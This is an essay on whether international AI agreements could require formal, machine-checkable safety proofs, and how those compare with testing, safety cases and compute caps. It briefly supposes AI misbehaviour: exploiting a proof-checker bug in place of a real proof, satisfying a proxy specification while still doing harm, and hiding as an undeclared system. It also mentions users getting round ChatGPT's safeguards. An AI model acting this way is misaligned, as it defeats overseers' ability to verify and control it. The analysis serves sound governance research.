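# Requiring safety proofs for AI in an international agreement

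## What a treaty clause requiring safety proofs would ask of states

A safety-proof clause would bar parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence from deploying any AI system above an agreed threshold without a machine-checkable proof that the system meets an agreed safety specification. The proof would be mathematical and detailed enough for a computer to confirm every step. The idea comes from computer scientists and advocates of stricter AI controls. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed such a clause.

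A clause requiring safety proofs is appealing because it seems to need little trust between states. Rival governments have little reason to believe each other's assurances, and test results are a weak substitute because testers can miss important failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives ChatGPT as an example. Evaluators worked on it for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof's validity, by contrast, doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a sceptic can check it independently.

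A government that signed the clause would still have to agree on a threshold and a specification with the other parties, make its own companies and agencies produce proofs, block any deployment that lacks one, and give the other parties a way to check that it had done all this. The word "deploys" does not cover training a system and may not cover using one inside the laboratory that built it, so negotiators who worry about those stages would need a broader verb.

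### Two things called verification

Computer scientists and arms-control experts mean different things by "verification". *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) called for "mathematical verification" as a national mission, meaning proofs about software. A month later, a group of presidents, prime ministers and other officials asked for an international institution that could "enable verification". They were using the word as it is used in treaties, to mean finding out whether the parties do what they promised.

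Here, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a written specification, and compliance checking means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement. The clause needs both, but they are easily confused. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proof certificates could help rival parties coordinate because they require so little trust. They cite nuclear treaties, which states could ratify largely because each could confirm that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military use. That was compliance checking, since inspectors looked at what states were doing with their facilities and material. A proof certificate applies to a written description of a system, so a government could hold a flawless certificate for a system that its rival never switched on.

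### Proof-carrying code

The technique behind the clause is thirty years old and was first developed for a much smaller problem. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let ordinary programs install small pieces of code in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has access to all of the computer's memory. They tested the technique on packet filters, short routines that select which packets of data arriving from the network should go to a given program. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one can also do the most damage there. The standard safeguard was to interpret the filter step by step and check each memory access as it happened, which made filters about ten times slower than Necula and Lee's.

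They called their alternative proof-carrying code. The software comes with a proof that it meets a stated rule, and the receiver checks the proof before running the software. The receiver first publishes the rule. Under the rule for packet filters, a filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards, which ensures that it finishes, and it must not change certain registers that the rest of the system depends on. The receiver also publishes what a filter may assume when it starts, for instance that the packet is at least 64 bytes long.

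The supplier writes a filter, finds a proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both. The receiver's software derives a logical formula from the filter's instructions which, if true, guarantees that every memory access is permitted. A small proof checker then confirms, step by step, that the supplier's proof establishes that formula. Because the receiver derives the formula from the code it received, a valid proof about a different program fails the check. For the same reason, a filter altered in transit can pass only if it is still safe.

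A simplified filter in this style, which accepts packets addressed to port 25 (the one for e-mail), might look like this:

```
given: length >= 64
given: reading 8 bytes at packet + i is allowed
       if 0 <= i < length and i is a multiple of 8

filter(packet, length):
    a = read8(packet + 8)      # to prove: 0 <= 8 < length
    i = port_position(a)       # depends on the packet's contents;
                               # a multiple of 8, never negative
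    if i >= length: return REJECT
    b = read8(packet + i)      # to prove: 0 <= i < length
    if port(b) == 25: return ACCEPT
    return REJECT
```

The proof shows that both reads stay inside the packet. The first does because the packet has a minimum length, and the second does because a line in the filter rejects the packet when `i` is too large. Without that line, some packet could cause an out-of-bounds read, so no proof would exist and the checker would reject the filter whatever the supplier attached.

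The proof does not cover whether the filter picks out e-mail. If the port number were changed from 25 to 80, the filter would pick out web traffic instead, and its safety proof would still hold. A filter that rejected every packet would also pass. Necula and Lee placed no condition on the filter's answer, although their method allows one, because the rule was meant to protect the kernel and a useless filter harms only the person who installed it. With AI systems, the danger usually comes from the answer.

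The technique is attractive for a treaty because most of the work falls to the supplier. The checker was about five pages of C, and a programmer who distrusts the published version can write another. It checked filters of 8 to 47 instructions in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Finding each proof took five to ten seconds, using a theorem prover that Necula and Lee describe as a toy and that sometimes needed manual help. The supplier's work also grows quickly. For a checksum routine with a loop, they had to write part of the reasoning by hand, though the routine had only 39 instructions and a large neural network is far bigger.

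Necula and Lee also explain why a digital signature cannot replace a safety proof. A signature shows where a program came from, and anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. For a foreign government, a national regulator's approval of an AI system has the same weakness.

### Specification, world model and verifier

To extend safety proofs from packet filters to AI, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, in which three components together produce a quantitative safety guarantee.

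A safety specification is a precise statement of what an AI system must or must not bring about. The four-part rule for packet filters is a small example. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties sit around level 3, and some look achievable, such as a rule that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. "Never give harmful advice" is far harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could instead use a proxy, something measurable that normally goes along with harm, but a system that optimises hard can satisfy the proxy and still do the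 harm.

A world model is the mathematical description of the system's surroundings that a safety proof assumes to be true. A proof needs one only if the rule covers what the system's outputs cause, rather than just the outputs themselves. The packet-filter work used a simplified description of a processor, which left out its cache, timing and interrupt handling as irrelevant to the task. That was sensible for the purpose, but attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that such models omit. An AI system's surroundings may also include people, whom nobody can model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of ways a person might behave and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step,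 a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if the error rate is one in a thousand, which is too low for a treaty to rely on, and 99.9 per cent if it is one in a million.

The verifier is the component that establishes how far the AI system satisfies the specification, given the world model. Its guarantees are also graded from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, automated attempts to provoke failures are at levels 4 and 5, and a formal proof that failure is impossible within the model is at level 9. The clause needs guarantees at the upper end of the scale because a foreign government that doubted a statistical guarantee would have to repeat the sampling on the system itself, whereas it could recheck a proof from the documents. Finding the proof may take an enormous search,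 but checking it does not, and the program that checks it can be short. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python. States would therefore have to agree on a logic and a checker, but could leave the methods of finding proofs to experts.

### Five questions for a state that relies on the clause

If a rival government announces a powerful new system and publishes its safety proof, anyone inclined to rely on that proof has five questions to ask.

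1. Is the proof valid?
2. Is the specification right?
3. Is the world model accurate?
4. Is the running system the one that the proof is about?
5. Are there other systems that nobody declared?

Necula and Lee could ignore the last two because, in their setting, the computer that checks a filter then loads and runs the same bytes. Under a treaty, one state checks the proof while another runs the system where the first cannot see it, and most of the difficulty with the clause comes from this separation.

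Checking that the proof is valid is the easy part. Any party can rerun the checker on its own machines, and can have its own programmers write one if it distrusts the official version. But the formula to be proved depends on the system's code, so the checking state needs either that code, which a leading developer will be reluctant to share, or a cryptographic method that avoids the need for it.

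A checker takes the specification as given, so it cannot establish whether the specification is right. People have to read it and ask what it leaves out, which they can do from abroad. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably count it as a merit of their approach that outsiders can audit and dispute a written specification, as they could not with a developer's unstated intentions. But whether the specification is right remains a matter of judgement, and two competent governments may disagree.

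Judging the world model is similar but requires more science. Foreign experts can compare its assumptions with what they know of physics, biology or human behaviour. But some of the best evidence appears only once the system is in use, so Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring during operation for signs that the model has gone wrong. The monitors and their logs would be in the deploying state's data centres.

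Nobody can tell from documents whether the system a developer is running is the one covered by the proof. A developer could submit a modest, well-behaved system for checking and run a different one. Ruling that out takes access to the machines, through inspectors or through hardware that reliably reports what it is running. Finding undeclared systems takes access to territory, or at least good intelligence about it, and better mathematics would not help. A state might have flawless proofs for a dozen declared systems and keep a thirteenth in a secret building, much as a state under nuclear safeguards might hide an enrichment plant.

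So the clause helps most with the question that a suspicious government would probably worry about least. It helps somewhat with the specification and the world model, because it forces people to write down their assumptions. It helps with substitution and concealment no more than any other AI treaty would.

### What governments have asked for instead

The official texts of autumn 2026 are about testing. In September, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China is on the published list of signatories. President Trump rejected any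 international scheme to govern AI in the same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response to the UN meetings by the head of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, rigorous safety standards and third-party evaluation. The declaration does not require safety proofs, although Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, signed it for the civil-society research organisation LawZero.

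Other proposals would restrict AI without requiring a proof. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree to stay below shared capability limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) welcomes the suggestion and asks whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligent systems, but these would not bind other states.

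The closest wording comes from Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants every country to license AI companies on condition that they "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before development and release. A formal proof would be one way to do this, but the statement does not specify a method. The institute's model bill for the United States, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* of 4 December 2026, relies on independent safety testing and an outright ban on the most dangerous systems.

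## The proposal to run only AI that carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro would go much further than the testing that governments have asked for. They want powerful computers to run a program only if it carries a proof that it meets safety rules suited to its level of risk. In their plan, AI systems first discover algorithms and knowledge, as they already do when they train on data. AI systems then rewrite the results as proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard bars makers of powerful hardware and operating systems from selling products that run any other code. The standard would apply first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, and then to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

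### Turning neural networks into provable code

The plan involves rewriting AI systems as ordinary software. Today's leading systems are neural networks, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people eventually deploy will not be, a view they call controversial. They expect this because the inside of a language model looks too messy to prove anything about. They argue that a neural network's advantage is in learning, because a training program can adjust its numbers little by little towards a better result, which is very hard to do with ordinary code. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could carry it out just as efficiently.

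The proposal still requires extracting the algorithm from the trained network. An AI system might write down what it knows as code, much as a physicist writes down how objects fall. Or another AI system might examine the network and work out what program it amounts to, a line of research called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

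In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated tool that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same job. His group then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that never appeared in training. Tegmark rightly called this a toy example. Everyone agrees what it means to add correctly, but it is hard to say what theorem one would prove about a model that drafts contracts and writes software.

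No frontier model comes with a proof of this kind, so a treaty that adopted the plan now would in practice ban them until somebody learned how to write the proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro think requiring proofs is worth the burden because of an argument from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. So if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable and hostile AI may well find. This is a good argument against relying on tests when the adversary is cleverer than the testers. It is less useful to a regulator, who learns only that nobody has found a proof, and the shortest one might be too long to write down. The argument also covers only what the axioms describe, which for a computer program is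 the computer.

An American drug company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug, and Tegmark and Omohundro want AI developers to carry the same burden. The comparison works well for who must produce the evidence, but less well for the evidence itself, because drug regulators rely on trials in a sample of patients and on the judgement of the people who read the results. Tegmark and Omohundro want enforcement to be fully automatic, with hardware blocking any AI that lacks a proof. No official could then be bribed or hurried into an approval, but there would also be no official to notice when an application satisfies the rule and is still dangerous.

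### A gate in front of a system that nobody understands

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something less drastic. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI sets a condition for each of three components. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or something comparable. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should be conservative where possible.

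The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. A neural network can remain a black box as long as something checks its outputs before they take effect. For example, a network that manages a power grid might propose a switching plan with a proof that no line will overload, and a small checker would approve or block the plan.

Requiring a proof for each action is much more practical than rewriting language models as ordinary code, but it changes what a foreign government has to verify. A single proof covering the whole system can be checked once. With a proof for each action, the foreign government has to know that the gate checking the proofs is still in place and that no output bypasses it, and it cannot enter the data centre to confirm either.

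### How good the world model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column here adds what each would leave for a distrustful government to examine.

| Level | World model | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Nothing in writing |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Its predictions, case by case |
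| 2 | A learned model that generates causal explanations | Whether it gives enough weight to established science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | Each assumption, with its own experts |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | The proof and the physics |
| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | The rule and the proof |

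The parties to a treaty would want level 3 or higher. Few interesting rules could meet level 5, which requires them to hold whatever the world is like. Engineers have written good models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control much of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for systems that deal directly with people, economies or delicate ecosystems. They expect AI to write the models for those systems, probably at level 2 or 3 and possibly at level 4. They would also mix levels within one system, using a strict model for the sensors and a looser one for the people nearby.

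Even a very good model wears out over a long run. An error rate of one in a million per step looks negligible over a thousand steps. Over a million steps, the same formula gives

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

A system that acts once a second takes a million steps in under twelve days. If the model behind the proof has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, even a flawless proof then supports only 37 per cent confidence that the system has kept to its specification. This is a lower bound, and the true figure could be much higher because many errors in a model do no harm. But raising the bound to 99 per cent over the same period would require an error rate of about one in a hundred million. Two rival governments would probably struggle to agree on such a rate for anything involving people. If one of them thought the rate was one in ten thousand, the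 bound would be practically zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Each proof then has to cover a shorter period. If the chance of an error is at most one in a million per step, a run of ten thousand steps has at least a 99 per cent chance of finishing without one. Over a hundred such runs in a row, that bound falls to 37 per cent, unless somebody uses the breaks to find out where the model has gone wrong and correct it. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the car to a safe state.

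### Whether certificates let rivals cooperate

The claim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that matters most for a treaty is that rivals who hardly trust each other could coordinate on proof certificates, as states did on nuclear treaties.

The proposal would suit two hostile neighbours that share a power line and each run their own copy of the same control software. Each can recheck the proof, argue about the specification and have its engineers go through the model of the line. Each knows what it is running because it installed the program itself. Either might install something else at its own end, but this would not weaken the guarantee for the other's equipment if the proof assumes nothing about what runs at the far end. Undeclared systems elsewhere would matter little.

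If the same neighbours promise each other not to deploy frontier AI without a safety proof, each will worry about what the other is running, and a certificate contains no information about that.

Some supporters of proofs say much the same. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, writes that anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question. She suggests starting with cryptography and supply-chain security, and says that adapting them will take more work. In a comment under Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro called the problem of an AI that hides itself "potentially huge". He thought that sensor networks might help if all parties had proof that the sensors would report only certain agreed events, but added that he did not yet understand the dynamics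 very well. Hardware that blocks unproved code would help against both substitution and concealment, but only if it were built into every powerful chip.

### What automated provers can now do

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could only predict that AI would become good enough at finding proofs. AI is now that good, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

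Nobody could have read all 17 million lines in a day, but the proof could be checked without doing so. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four things that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed. The statement of the hypothesis was right, since it came from Mathlib and experts had already vetted it. The code compiled when dozens of people tried it themselves. Two independent tools found that the code proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

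*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports checking times for the exported proof, which fills about 62 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. Sutherland posted the files with instructions, so a foreign ministry with one large computer could have repeated the check the same day.

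Two details of the episode would matter to states that distrust each other. First, the checkers read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere. Second, the versions of two checkers that came with a recent release of Lean gave no verdict, because they did not support one construction in the proof. They had found no error, and a newer version of one of them soon accepted the proof. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, or a government could call the lack of a verdict a failure whenever that suited it.

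Checkers can also have bugs, some of which could let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's own checker. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but thought that checkers now needed proofs of their own. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still undermine the checker, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language, and a false proof would now have to get past both versions in the same way.

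All this comes close to settling whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the proof is about the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. A short, natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement without an error. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but anyone who saw only "checked in Lean" would have been misled.

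The error in the botched version of Fermat's theorem would at least come to light, because no one can prove a false statement. An error in a safety specification usually makes the proof easier. If the drafters forget a kind of harm, the proof doesn't have to rule it out. A specification can also be too long to read through. Xena also discusses a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI, and the author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeds, but a successful proof is not such evidence for a safety specification, because the proof may have succeeded only because the specification left something out.

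Better provers don't improve the world model either. A prover works out what follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that people behave as the model predicts. If anything, faster provers make it easier to produce valid proofs from bad models.

Recent work on verifying software is more directly useful to a treaty. The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls that seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. They wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of C. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4, announced in August that it had finished proving that the kernel isolates programs from one another on 64-bit Arm processors. The result depends on a published list of assumptions.

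Language models now do much of this work. Langley used them for the proofs in a Lean program that unpacks compressed files. In a larger demonstration, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs that people had missed for years. These properties concern the program itself, and their world model is little more than a description of a processor. Such proofs could protect the computers, gates and checkers that a treaty would depend on. Whether a language model will help somebody build a weapon is a different kind of question, and nobody has a comparable proof about it.

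### Whether anyone can validate the model

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can describe the world accurately enough to prove an AI safe. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect.

Omohundro replied in the comments on the essay that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have built formal models of fluids, materials and machines on top of it. He added that designers can choose systems they know how to verify, rather than having to verify any system. He has a good case on software and hardware. Another commenter disputed the rest, arguing that engineers' approximations are local and rely heavily on measurement, and that nobody has come close to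 deriving how water freezes from fundamental theory without observing ice.

A third commenter raised a problem that would remain even if physics were complete. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But if the program is connected to the internet, some sequence of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Proving that the program will never send that sequence would require a model of the server, including the bug, and of every other machine the program might reach. This problem arises even within software, where every part is in principle fully knowable.

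Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects any sequence that could be used to harm human health. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that this sort of modelling would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, given how much human RNA has no known function. A machine that only refuses sequences on a fixed list would need almost no biology, and somebody could probably prove that it does so, but it would let through any dangerous sequence missing from the list.

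Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and offer three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in which case the guarantee weakens to match. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but as the arithmetic shows, a guarantee can weaken until it is worthless. Another is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. This seems to me the weakest of the three, or at least it proves less than they need. A safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can adjust it along the way. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it.

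Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, and it should matter to a developer choosing between proofs and tests. A company that tests a chatbot also assumes that its users will behave like its testers, and usually doesn't write that down. But proofs were attractive for a treaty because they require so little trust. Once a guarantee depends on a contested model of human behaviour, a government that accepts it is trusting the people who built the model, much as it would be trusting testers.

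### What Britain is paying for now

The most substantial public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that blocks any output without an acceptable proof.

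The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had dropped a competition to fund a specialist machine-learning team because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now carry data that once travelled on dedicated wires.

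The other change was a decision to concentrate on making society more resilient, because Ammann, who now directs the programme, had concluded by May 2026 that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA's *Funded projects* page invites applications for work on cybersecurity, which doesn't depend on a treaty. For example, a verified firewall protects a British power station even if no other government signs an agreement. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

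## Draft agreements that ban powerful AI until it is shown to be safe

Researchers at ARIA and elsewhere are working on safety proofs while companies go on building stronger systems. Under several draft agreements, states would instead ban the most powerful AI first and lift the ban once somebody had shown that doing so was safe. The drafts differ on what would count as showing this. One mentions proof, while under others an argued case, a good research record or broad agreement among scientists would be enough.

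### A cap that a proof might raise

The mention of proof comes in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, through a compute cap, an agreed limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. The essay's *Appendixes* set the limits at $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ per second for running. A cluster operating at the running limit would reach the training limit in about 116 days. No developer had reached the training limit when Aguirre wrote the essay in March 2025.

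The total includes preparing the data and any later fine-tuning. If a small model learned from a larger model's answers, the total also includes the larger model's training. Otherwise a developer could stay under the cap by splitting a huge training effort across several models.

The United States would move first, asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. It would then register all runs above $10^{25}$ operations and require regular permission from a remote overseer for large clusters. Next, the countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency and the signatories would agree on limits, and each country would give those limits legal force.

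The agency could lower the cap if better algorithms made smaller systems dangerous. It could also raise the cap if that seemed safe and advisable "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Of all the drafts, this one comes closest to requiring proof of safety, but the word "say" makes proof only an example of the standard.

Below the cap, Aguirre sorts systems into tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy (acting over many steps without supervision), generality (handling tasks they were not trained for) and intelligence (matching human experts). Systems in most tiers need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

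| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, plus specific requirements |
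| RT-4 | Above either limit | No training until states agree to lift the cap | No deployment until states agree to lift the cap |

The specific requirements for RT-3 include a kill switch that nobody can remove, resistance to malicious use, and alignment with human values. One can imagine a theorem about the kill switch, but proving alignment with human values would need a specification near the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, and nobody knows how to write one.

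A proof requirement is hard to apply to the top tier, because the ban covers training as well as deployment. The claim to be proved depends on the finished code, which doesn't exist until the network has been trained. A developer could prove something in advance about a gate that will check the outputs of the trained network. But the proof would also have to cover the training period, since the network could do harm before deployment.

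A cap also applies to everyone, while a proof covers only one system or design. If the agency raised the cap because one developer had a proof, competitors could use the higher limit for systems that have no proof. The agency would do better to exempt the system with the proof and leave the cap unchanged.

Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre's standard is broader. He defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of some event, together with a reason to believe the number. He treats formal proof, such as a proof that a human can always shut a program down, as the strongest reason. His proposed liability rules would spare a developer the strictest treatment if its system were provably safe or if a risk analysis put the expected harm at a negligible level.

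### A ban run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation known for arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter than Aguirre's plan. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and further training of existing models that uses more than $10^{23}$. Any permitted run above $10^{22}$ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above the main limit by mid-2025.

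The limits are low partly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train today would take $10^{22}$ a little over four years from now, and a developer could then train it without being monitored. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make frontier AI more capable or cheaper to train.

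An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of a technical body that sets the detailed limits. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave this role to a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could have changed the training limit, so the United States or China could have been outvoted on whether to raise it, which neither would be likely to accept. Under the later version, neither can be outvoted, but either one alone can keep the ban in place.

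Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions: years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims people intend), an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the commentary, not in the articles on duration and revision. Under those articles, the agreement has unlimited duration and the council can amend it by consensus. The two governments could therefore lift the ban without any evidence of safety, or keep it despite a perfect proof.

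Most of the draft's provisions concern locating chips and checking what they are being used for. A compute cap doesn't require a specification of safe behaviour or a model of the world, but the question of how to produce them arises when someone asks to lift the cap.

### Weaker conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Those proposals set thresholds for regulation ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Under the recommended treaty, a network of government AI safety institutes would set the threshold. The institutes would examine models above it during development, with access to their inner workings, and could demand a safety case. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk,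 governments would have to make the developer pause.

The draft is unclear about what happens when the institutes can't decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues first say that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which would hold back a model they were unsure about. They then say that states must ensure a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the same model go ahead. Such cases would be common with present testing methods, so negotiators would have to choose between the two rules.

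In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public appeal that doesn't set out a treaty. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

| Draft | What it bans | What would lift the ban | Who judges | Who can block |
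|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training above $10^{27}$ operations, or running above $10^{20}$ per second | A finding that a higher cap is safe, perhaps at the level of proof | A new agency together with the signatories | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above $10^{24}$ operations, and some research | Perhaps a record of solved alignment problems, expert consensus and controls on misuse | The United States and China | Either of them |
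| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing at first; developers must pause if the risk is unacceptable | Audits and possibly a safety case | AI safety institutes | Left open if institutes disagree |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Left open | Left open |

### What a safety case or a consensus would change

Governments need to argue only about the specification and the world model used in a formal proof, but they may have to argue about every step of a safety case. A typical safety case might combine test results, a description of the developer's monitoring, experiments on smaller models and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A foreign expert can dispute any of these, as well as whether together they support the conclusion.

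Developers can write safety cases now, even for systems that nobody can describe mathematically. Other industries use them, sometimes with numerical risk targets. Scholefield and colleagues mention an American goal that a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage should be below one in ten thousand a year. A hundred reactors that just met this goal would together have about a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year, and a regulator can decide whether that is acceptable. Nobody has a comparably trusted way to quantify the risk that a frontier model will escape its developer's control.

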